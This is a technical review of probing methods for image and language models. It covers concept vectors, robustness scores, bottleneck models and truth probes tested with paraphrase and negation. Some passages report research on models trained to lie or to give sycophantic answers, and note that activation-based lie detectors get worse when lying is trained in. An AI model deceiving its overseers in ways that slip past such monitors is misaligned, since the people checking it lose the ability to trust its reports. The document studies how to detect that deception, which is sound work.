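Researchers usually judge a concept activation vector (CAV) by how accurately its probe separates new images with the concept from those without it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that a probe can do this fairly well without having learned the concept. They also tested probes with mirror flips and other changes that preserve the concept, and their results show how a symmetry test can go wrong.

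### A probe that never saw a horse

They worked with ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and with 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. To train a CAV for "horse", they ran 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without through the network and recorded the activations z at a late layer. They then fitted a linear probe, which answers "horse" when

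v·z + b > 0.

The weights v, scaled to length 1, are the CAV. Because the layer has about 100,000 activations and the training set has only 100 images, many different directions separate the two groups perfectly. If most of the horses stand in fields, nothing in the training favours a direction for horses over a direction for grass.

To see how much this matters, the researchers built a "false-positive CAV" for each concept. For the concept "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on more photographs without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these 50 photographs from the original horse-free ones. Although the false-positive probes were trained without any images of their concepts, they detected the real concepts in test images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

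The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept.

The accuracy result is better evidence for this than the cosine. The researchers used the first probe to pick the false positives, and both probes shared their horse-free training images, so the two CAVs would be somewhat similar whatever the first probe had learned. Repeating the procedure with a first probe trained on random labels would measure that baseline similarity. The false positives for "dog" also seemed to depend on features of living animals rather than background, and those features are much closer to the concept than grass is to "horse".

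The ordinary CAVs do capture something relevant. Moving the activations in the "dog" direction raised the network's probability for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated categories.

### The augmentation robustness score

A mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse, so a flip should barely change the output of a horse probe. Let Δz be the difference between the layer's activations for the original image and for the transformed one. The probe's output then changes by v·Δz. Because v has length 1, this change can't be larger than ‖Δz‖, the length of the whole change in activations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore define augmentation robustness as

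R = 1 − mean( |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖ ),

where the mean is over test images. The fraction is the absolute cosine between the CAV and the change. R is 1 if the activations change only at right angles to the CAV, and 0 if they change only along it.

The study compared five ways of obtaining a CAV. The classifier method is the one described above. The pattern method subtracts the average activations of images without the concept from the average of images with it. The segmentation method trains the weights to respond inside the object's outline. The mixed method averages the classifier and segmentation CAVs, and the joint method trains on both objectives at once. Each method also has a position-free version, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

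| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, new backgrounds | R, flip | R, noise | R, greyscale | R, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.544 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
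| Classifier, position-free | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Joint, position-free | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.956 |
| Mixed, position-free | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Pattern, position-free | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, position-free | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

For flips, every method has an R between 0.983 and 0.998, which suggests almost perfect invariance. But R also stays high when the backgrounds of the test images are replaced, even though accuracy is then only 53.5% to 60.7%, not much better than guessing. The ordinary classifier probe has an R of 0.938 for new backgrounds, although they cut its accuracy from 83% to 55%.

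### What a random direction would score

The natural control for a CAV is a random direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't report R for this control, so the calculation below is not theirs.

Let v be a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. Its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/d on average. When d is large, the cosine is approximately normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. This gives

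expected |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πd)).

The probes use the output of the first block of ResNet50's last stage. At the usual image size, this output has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so d = 100,352. The expected cosine is then about 0.0025, and R is about 0.9975.

This floor is the same for flips, noise, greyscale and new backgrounds, because a random direction is unrelated to all of them. Only one of the 40 robustness scores in the table is higher, the 0.998 for flips in the last row, so by this measure a random direction is more robust than almost every trained probe.

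Trained probes score lower than random directions because they have to use directions in which the activations differ between images, and a flip also changes the activations in some of those directions. Activations along a random direction change little with either the flip or the concept.

Other scores for concept explanations have failed in the same way. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a sanity check in which explanations made of random concepts should score worse. One existing measure gave a top-1 accuracy of 9% to an explanation that was perfect by construction and 98% to a random one.

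### Comparing the change with the concept

R divides the change in the probe's output by the change in all the activations, most of which may have nothing to do with the concept. A more useful comparison is with the difference that the concept itself makes:

relative change = mean |v·Δz| / (m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ is the average of v·z over images with the concept and m₀ is the average over images without it. A value of 0.1 would mean that the transformation moves the probe's output by a tenth of the gap between the two groups. If the gap is zero or negative, the probe hasn't found the concept in these images, and its robustness doesn't matter.

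Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a flip moves the activations a distance of 50, and the average activations with and without the concept are 12 apart. The trained CAV has an absolute cosine of 0.011 with the change, as in the table's first row, and a cosine of 0.4 with the difference between the averages. The random direction has a typical absolute cosine of 0.0025 with each.

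| | Change in output | Gap | R | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CAV | 0.55 | 4.8 | 0.989 | 0.11 |
| Random direction | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.9975 | about 4 |

The random direction ranks first on R, while the trained CAV does clearly better on relative change. The number of dimensions makes both the change and the gap small for a random direction, so its effect cancels when one is divided by the other.

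An earlier paper, *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, makes a similar correction by dividing an activation's variance under a transformation by its variance across different images. A result of 0.5 means that the variance under the transformation is half the variance across images. This ratio needs no concept labels, but it is less specific than the gap m₁ − m₀ because it counts every difference between images. A probe that had learned brightness could therefore do well on it.

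A grass probe could still have a large gap if most photographs of horses contain grass. The gap should therefore be measured on images with matched backgrounds, such as fields with and without horses.

### Why a flip can't expose a grass probe

Flipping a photograph of a horse in a field leaves both the horse and the grass in the picture. A horse probe and a grass probe should each give the same output before and after the flip, so no score based on flips can distinguish them.

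A useful transformation preserves the concept and changes whatever the probe might have learned instead. If the horse is pasted onto a beach, a horse probe's output should stay positive and a grass probe's should become negative. The matching answer-changing transformation is to remove the horse from the field, after which only the grass probe's output should be positive. Converting the image to greyscale is only a partial test, because it would reveal a probe's reliance on the colour of grass but perhaps not on its texture.

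The accuracies on new backgrounds in *Probing the Probes* come from such a test, with replacement backgrounds that did not contain the concept. Segmentation probes did best, but they were much less accurate than the others on ordinary photographs. The paper also measured the share of each probe's positive evidence that came from inside the object's outline, which was 16% for the ordinary classifier probe and 23% for the segmentation probe. These low shares are consistent with reliance on backgrounds, but each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the image, so evidence outside the outline may still come from the object.

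An accuracy of 55% doesn't prove that a probe learned only the background, because replacing a background changes several things at once. Some of the objects filled as little as 1% of the image, so the replacement could change almost all of the network's input. Cut-out edges also look unnatural. The researchers set the probe's threshold on ordinary photographs. If pasting raised every output above that threshold, the probe would classify every image as containing a horse and score 50%, even if the images with horses still had the highest outputs.

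To check for these problems, a tester can paste the horse onto another field, which shows how much damage the pasting does by itself. Comparing the outputs, and not just the yes-or-no answers, for images with and without the concept would reveal a shifted threshold. The tester should also check that the network still recognises the horse.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) studied backgrounds in more detail in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. Their probes apply a concept vector at every position in a layer to mark where the object is. They pasted objects onto ten kinds of background and measured the overlap between the marked area and the object's true area, then averaged the results over seven networks. For horses, the overlap was 8.0% higher on fields than on backgrounds in general, and 12.5% lower indoors.

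The average gain on fields across all 20 concepts in that experiment was about 7%, so the gain for horses may not reflect a learned link between horses and fields. Plain backgrounds seem to make most objects easier to find, and machinery made nearly all of them harder to find. The probes for cars did worse on roads than on fields. Indoor scenes give clearer evidence of learned associations, because most concepts lost overlap there while cats, sofas, potted plants and television monitors gained. A tester should therefore compare each concept's result on a background with the average for other concepts on the same background.

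The pasted backgrounds can also contain the concept. Schwalbe and colleagues filtered out backgrounds in which a classifier ranked the concept among its top five guesses, but they acknowledge that this filtering is error-prone and that most indoor scenes contain a chair. A probe that correctly marks such a chair is penalized. The same problem may explain why potted plants scored 16.5% worse against garden backgrounds.

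Training the concept vectors on images with randomised backgrounds improved their results on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One new background per training image was enough. A weakness that retraining removes probably came from the images used to define the concept, while one that remains may come from the network.

### Probes that ignore position

As shown earlier, a probe on a layer whose activations shift with the image is invariant to shifts only if it weights every position equally. The position-free probes in *Probing the Probes*, which the paper calls translation-invariant, do this by having one weight α for each channel. The probe's output then depends only on the channel totals:

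v·z = Σ α_c s_c,

where s_c is the sum of channel c over all positions. This leaves 2,048 weights to learn instead of 100,352.

For the classifier method, the change raised accuracy from 0.829 to 0.848, and accuracy on new backgrounds from 0.551 to 0.571. These gains are modest, but the new probe has 49 times fewer weights. The flip score also rose, from 0.989 to 0.995, but this is weaker evidence of improvement. If a flip simply mirrors each channel's map, the channel totals stay the same and any set of weights gets a perfect score, as with a probe on an invariant layer. Even if the maps are not mirrored exactly, a random position-free probe would score at least 0.982 on average, by the earlier calculation with d = 2,048.

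Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image contributed to the output of a position-sensitive probe for "building", and the upper corners often stood out. They suspect that the probe used the corners to detect sky, and so whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Since a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, they propose that the focus on corners comes from padding, which can give the network information about where the edges of the image are.

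Position-free probes showed much less of this effect, but still some. They can't give a corner extra weight, so the remaining effect must come from channels that are more active there. A horizontal flip probably wouldn't reveal the effect either, because it only swaps the upper corners, and both often show sky in outdoor photographs.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores a list of named concepts, and a final layer predicts the class from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "yellow belly" and "black crown" before predicting the species. The concept scores serve as the explanation, so several recent studies have tested whether they stay stable when the image changes.

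In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on pictures made by an image generator. Their "geometric" changes add noise to the generator's input, which alters the picture gradually rather than flipping or rotating it. Their "semantic" changes switch individual concepts on or off inside the generator.

The bottleneck gave no general protection against altered predictions. On pictures of birds, the smallest geometric change altered 31.4% of the bottleneck model's predictions and 27.1% of the ordinary classifier's. Switching five of the 15 concepts altered 80.1% and 77.7%, respectively, the only difference between the models that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a dataset with ten easily distinguished categories, switching five concepts altered fewer than 1% of either model's predictions.

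These experiments measure sensitivity, but they can't show which changed predictions were wrong. Switching five of a bird's 15 concepts may turn it into a different species, and so may noise in the generator. Neither change is a symmetry, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

Blur, fog and dead pixels are closer to symmetries, at least when mild. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) applied ten such corruptions to photographs and tested three bottleneck models. At the harshest setting, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images, but the models' average accuracy also fell, from 70–75% to 27–35%. A fair test of the concepts would therefore need a filter like the one Kiourti and colleagues propose, which keeps only images whose prediction did not change.

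One of their examples shows again why a change in a concept score should be compared with the score's normal variation. In one model, random dead pixels lowered a cockatoo's top concept score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. That concept's score normally varies between images by only about 0.00003. In units of this variation, the score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's answer changed from cockatoo to egret. A monitor that tracked the overall size of the scores would have missed the drop.

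They also ranked the concepts by how much each one's score changed under corruption, then retrained the final layer using only the most stable ones. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on a dataset of birds. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full set, so the ranking contained useful information, though this doesn't show that the stable concepts are named correctly.

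A bottleneck model's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random concept vectors that were nearly as accurate as ones with meaningful concepts. With enough random vectors, the concept scores preserve most of the information in the activations, and the final layer can learn to use it.

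The main task used synthetic pictures with known shapes, colours and textures. The researchers also trained concept vectors on images that looked very different from these. The vectors detected their concepts with 98% accuracy on the images they came from, but only 77% on the task's images. The full model still classified every picture correctly because its final layer had learned to compensate. When the researchers replaced that layer with a fixed rule that required correct concepts, accuracy fell to 21%. A concept vector can therefore fail simply because the images that define its concept don't resemble the images it is used on.

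They also found that concept vectors trained with 25% of the labels randomly wrong had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the true concept directions, yet detected the concepts with 98% accuracy. A low cosine between two concept vectors is therefore poor evidence that they detect different things, so testers should compare the vectors' outputs on the same images.

Backgrounds can also mislead the final layer even when the concept scores are correct. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes bottleneck models that used background concepts, such as water, to identify waterbirds. Retraining a standard linear version with only bird-related concepts raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by about 13 percentage points. The original "water" scores may have been correct, so a test that swaps image backgrounds in a bottleneck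 model's inputs should record the concept scores as well as the final prediction.

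## Testing probes of language models with paraphrase and negation

A truth probe is trained to tell true statements, such as "Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "Paris is in Japan". It usually reads a language model's activations at the last word of the statement. Researchers hope such a probe could detect when a model outputs a statement that its activations represent as false.

Paraphrase and negation can both test whether a probe has learned to detect truth. Paraphrasing a statement preserves its truth value, at least approximately, so the probe's output should barely change. Negating the statement reverses its truth value, so the output should switch between true and false. Negation is the more demanding test because it can reverse the truth value while keeping nearly every word. A probe that had learned which places people mention together would give the same answer for "Paris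 is in France" and "Paris is not in France."

Most studies evaluate probes by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a test set, so if a rewording raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same even though many of the probe's yes-or-no answers might change.

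For negation, an AUC below 0.5 is informative. Suppose a probe ignores the word "not". Each negated statement then gets the same score as its original, but the correct label has flipped, so

AUC(negated) = 1 − AUC(original).

An AUC near 0 on the negated statements means that the probe's scores depend on a statement's content but not on whether it is negated. If such a probe has an AUC of 0.98 on the originals, it would have an AUC of 0.02 on the negations. An AUC near 0.5 means that the scores no longer separate true statements from false ones.

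### Three paraphrase tests

Three recent studies trained probes on one wording and tested them on another, with very different results. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five language models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained a probe to tell the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) did the same for medical exam questions.

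| Study | Rewording | AUC, original wording | AUC, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari | Questions: synonyms, new sentence structure, or translation into another language and back | at least 0.9997 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Cho and colleagues | Answers: an added opening phrase | 0.94 | 0.926 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Questions and answers: in the style of a patient, a clinical note or a casual post | 0.775 | about 0.68 |

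Zolfaghari concludes that the honesty direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased. But the near-perfect starting score is doubtful. In a control, Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. A probe could tell these copies apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward, so training alone leaves a trace strong enough to produce such a score. Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the honesty signal because their directions have an average cosine below 0.05. But different training runs can leave different traces, so the trace that separates the two control copies may point in a different direction from the one that separates the honest copy from the dishonest one.

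The pattern of failures is also odd. The same probes scored 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, even though its questions covered different subjects in different words. A training trace would explain these scores, since it is present whatever the question, but it should then survive a paraphrase too. Swapping in synonyms also lowered the scores about as much as translating a question and back. If the direction depended on wording, the lighter edits should have lowered them less. Something besides the wording, such as the input format, may have changed between the main experiment and the paraphrase test. Zolfaghari compares scores on the 106 reworded questions with the scores from the main experiment. Running the same 106 questions in their original wording through the paraphrase procedure would show how much of the drop comes from the rewording.

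The test by Cho and colleagues is much easier to pass. They put phrases such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," in front of each answer without changing the answer itself. Their probe reads the last token, which these phrases do not alter, so a probe that had learned to associate particular words with incorrect answers would also pass. They report a 7.2% loss, but this compares the probe's score on unseen questions with the added phrases to its score of 0.998 on the training questions without them. For the same model, the probe scores 0.94 on unseen questions without the phrases, so adding them lowers the score by only about 0.01. They also found that correctness accounted for 17 times as much variance as phrasing, but they measured this in a subspace chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

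Mishra and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of rewording. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. Using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in every style. The average loss outside the textbook style was 0.095, and clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest style for every model. The loss was similar, at 0.079, when a second model did the rewriting.

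The textbook score of 0.775 was only 0.275 above chance, so a loss of 0.095 removes about a third of that margin. Mishra and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the truth direction "largely robust" to style. Training the probe on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 on average, so much of the loss seems to come from training on only one.

The probe's answers changed more across writing styles than its rankings did. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in casual posts. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, accuracy fell from 74% on textbook questions to between 59.5% and 64.5% in the other styles. A tester who reported only the AUC would miss most of this shift, so a paraphrase test should also compare the probe's outputs for each statement and its rewording.

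### Typos, word order and translation

A probe trained on one wording can fail on another even if the model still separates true from false, because the activations may have moved to a different region. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim et al., 2025) rules this out by training and testing a new probe on each altered version of the data. Such a probe fails only if true and false statements have become harder to tell apart.

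The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten language models. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary writing. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Translation, however, lowered the AUC without raising perplexity.

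Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to surface form. Their data support this claim about the models better than they would support the claim that probes are unfaithful. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was true. For Llama 3.1 8B, these answers got worse faster than the probes, with a slope of −0.64 against perplexity, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a non-linear one. The model itself had stopped respecting the symmetry, so a faithful probe should have got worse too. Some of the edits may also have removed information, since a badly misspelled name may no longer identify anyone.

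Haller and colleagues did not test free paraphrases, because they found it hard to generate ones that were both unusual and reliably faithful to the original. Their results therefore don't contradict the smaller loss that Mishra and colleagues found. The clinical notes and casual posts in the medical study had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, yet most of the signal remained, so unusual text alone does not seem to be enough to make a probe fail.

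### Why the results disagree

The kind of paraphrase explains much of the difference between the two studies of correct answers. Adding an opening phrase changes the text very little and barely reduces the probe's performance, while a full rewrite reduces it more. The collapse that Zolfaghari found is harder to compare with these results, because that probe had different labels. Zolfaghari does not claim that the "dishonest" copies still encode the right answers, so the probe may never have measured honesty.

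*Did You Lie?* suggests that some lie detectors work less well when a model has been trained to lie. It tested detectors on 13 such models, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse when lying had been trained in.

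The data used to train the probe can matter more than wording. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on two other medical exams, the AUC fell by 0.12 on one and by 0.21 on the other, MedMCQA. They then rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training exam, keeping the answers fixed. The AUC only went from 0.561 to 0.559, so the format did not cause the drop. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written.

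Cho and colleagues found a similar dependence. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, mostly well below chance, although a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. HaluEval therefore contains a readable signal, but the direction learned from TruthfulQA doesn't match it. Training on several datasets together raised the average on unseen ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger, instruction-tuned models, but barely improved it for the three small GPT-2 models.

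To explain this pattern, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model contains some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular domains, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (such as facts about the world, logic or events in fiction) transferred well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so at least one general direction exists.

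Ying and colleagues also offer a reason why a low cosine between two probes can mislead, as it did for the concept vectors trained on partly wrong labels. The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. Weighting directions by how much the activations vary along them raised this to 98%. Thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary can therefore hide a real similarity, which may have happened with the low cosine that Zolfaghari reports.

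Results also depend on the language model. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* found that rewording an instruction changed probe results for Gemma-2 but hardly affected those for Llama-3.1. Nobody has yet tested all these designs with the same paraphrases, training data and models, so the size of each effect remains uncertain. Current evidence gives little reason to expect a truth probe trained on one narrow dataset to pass a demanding paraphrase test, and its failure is weak evidence about whether the model has a more general representation of truth.

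### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods of finding truth in a model's activations. The first, a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements, failed on negated versions of those statements. The second, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels and is described below. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that both methods fail to generalise "in very basic ways". They ran these tests on LLaMA 30B, according to their summary, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*.

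Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the fault lay in the language models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. Probes of Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Probes of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B passed on four each, those of Llama-3.1-70B on five, and those of its instruction-trained version on all six. Simple and complex probes did about equally well on the more capable models. As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, and the probes' AUC on affirmative statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

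The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that followed negation only slightly more often than it ignored it would pass. The models differ in generation and training data as well as capability, and they all come from one developer. Greater capability also doesn't help with every transformation. Of the models Haller and colleagues tested, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, lost the separation between true and false statements fastest under surface changes.

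Haller and colleagues gave a third explanation of the negation failures, attributing Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the trained probe and not to the model's representations. Their evidence is that a new non-linear probe, trained on negated statements, separated true from false as well as the original probe had.

These accounts are compatible if models represent truth along more than one direction. Mishra and colleagues cite Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who found a two-dimensional truth subspace in several models. Both directions in it track truth, one in the same way for every statement and the other with a sign that flips when the statement is negated.

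Let g be the strength of the general direction and q the strength of the one that flips. A true affirmative statement then sits at (g, q) and a false one at (−g, −q). A true negated statement sits at (g, −q) and a false one at (−g, q). A probe that takes the difference between the average true and false activations, using affirmative statements only, points along (g, q). It gives a true negated statement the score

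g × g + q × (−q) = g² − q².

This is positive, as it should be, only if g is larger than q. Two invented cases show the difference:

| Statement | Score if g = 2, q = 1 | Score if g = 1, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 5 | 5 |
| False, affirmative | −5 | −5 |
| True, negated | 3 | −3 |
| False, negated | −3 | 3 |

The affirmative scores are identical, so the researcher would see no sign of a problem in the training data. In the second case, the probe misclassifies every negated statement, as Levinstein and Herrmann's results might lead one to expect. A new probe trained on negated statements would point along (g, −q) and classify them all correctly in both cases, as Haller and colleagues found. If more capable models have a stronger general direction, the probes that Bao and colleagues trained would improve with capability.

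A probe trained on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements would point along (g, 0), because the flipping parts cancel. It would classify all four rows correctly as long as g was above zero. Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements in this experiment, so their result doesn't show that the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. The weaker models may also misread negation, in which case a faithful probe should fail. Asking each model whether the negated statements are true would help distinguish these explanations.

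The medical study provides little evidence on negation. Mishra and colleagues read 32 of the most confident errors made by their probe of Llama-3-8B and found that seven were correct answers containing a negation. The probe gave one of these, "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent", a probability of 0.000. They did not count how many correct negated answers the probe accepted, so the error rate for negation is unknown. A paired test of each answer in affirmative and negated forms would measure it.

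### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt turned the negation rule into a way of finding a truth direction in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺, which answers "yes", and x⁻, which answers "no". One of them must be right. The method looks for a linear probe whose output p, read as the probability that a text is true, satisfies

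p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1.

A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this without finding anything, so the method also rewards confidence. For each pair, it minimises

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

A probe can also easily reach zero loss by detecting whether a text ends in "yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. The probe's answer to a question is then the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Since a consistent probe with its answers reversed has the same loss, someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate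 than asking the model directly.

Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that truth is not the only feature that satisfies the rule. Take any yes-or-no feature h of the question, such as whether it mentions a city. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q),

where q is the question. The two outputs add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. The probe's answer to the question is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is just h(q). This probe would answer "yes" to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Japan?", because both mention a city, and it would have a perfect score.

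Probes with an imperfect score have the same problem. Exchanging the two outputs for any one question reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Doing this for selected questions could turn any probe into one that gives any desired list of answers with the same loss.

The proof allows any function, but contrast-consistent search uses a linear probe, which can find only features that the model's activations make available in a linear form. Truth might be one of the few such features, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the probes find in practice. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and the probes often learned which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to predict her opinion. A probe trained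 with labels could still recover the review's sentiment from the activations, so the unlabelled method had found a more prominent feature instead.

In response, Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They group similar activations and subtract each group's average, which removes features such as the added word before the search begins. They report that this helps with such distractions but acknowledge that it does not separate a model's knowledge from what a character it is simulating would say.

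The method can still find something close to truth when truth is prominent. Cho and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA, where it reached an AUC of 0.85 on Mistral-7B and 0.80 on Qwen2-7B. Probes trained with labels reached 0.92 and 0.94. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the method reached only 0.54, compared with 0.80 with labels.

Contrast-consistent search is designed to minimize its loss, so a low loss isn't evidence that it has found truth. Testing a saliency map with shifts after averaging it over shifts is circular in the same way. Also requiring paraphrase invariance would exclude features tied to particular words, but not the feature "most people believe this", which survives paraphrase and reverses under negation almost exactly as truth does. Separating the two requires statements on which they differ, such as common misconceptions.

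### What wording alone can predict

A truth probe may also score well because the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this directly. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from simple properties of the input, without the language model's activations. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

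U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A floor measures how much can be predicted from the wording alone, unlike the control tasks described earlier, which measure what a probe can memorise. A probe that scores at or below the floor provides no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

Garg applied this to a study by Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found linear truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the statements. These classifiers were near chance on most of the datasets, but they were 97 to 99% accurate on statements comparing two numbers, because the number words are enough to predict whether such a statement is true. If all the numbers are below a hundred, for example, a statement that begins "Ninety-two is larger than" is usually true. Training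 and testing a probe on these statements can therefore reveal very little about the model.

Transfer between datasets was much better evidence. Garg trained the text classifiers on the number comparisons and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, where they scored 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer. With the ceiling set to 1,

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

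In another transfer test, the text classifiers trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated statements about translations, while the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. This is good evidence that a probe trained on both kinds of statement can classify negated statements correctly on a new topic, as the two-direction picture predicts. Wording, at least as captured by short sequences of letters and words, can't explain the result.

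The floor depends on which simple properties the tester chooses, and a floor that leaves out an important one will make the probe look better than it is. Garg recommends choosing the properties before looking at the probe's score and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors of increasing strength. For some published probes, even a simple floor accounted for the result. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or income level from a chatbot's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, but classifiers given only the conversation text scored 0.92 to 0.98.

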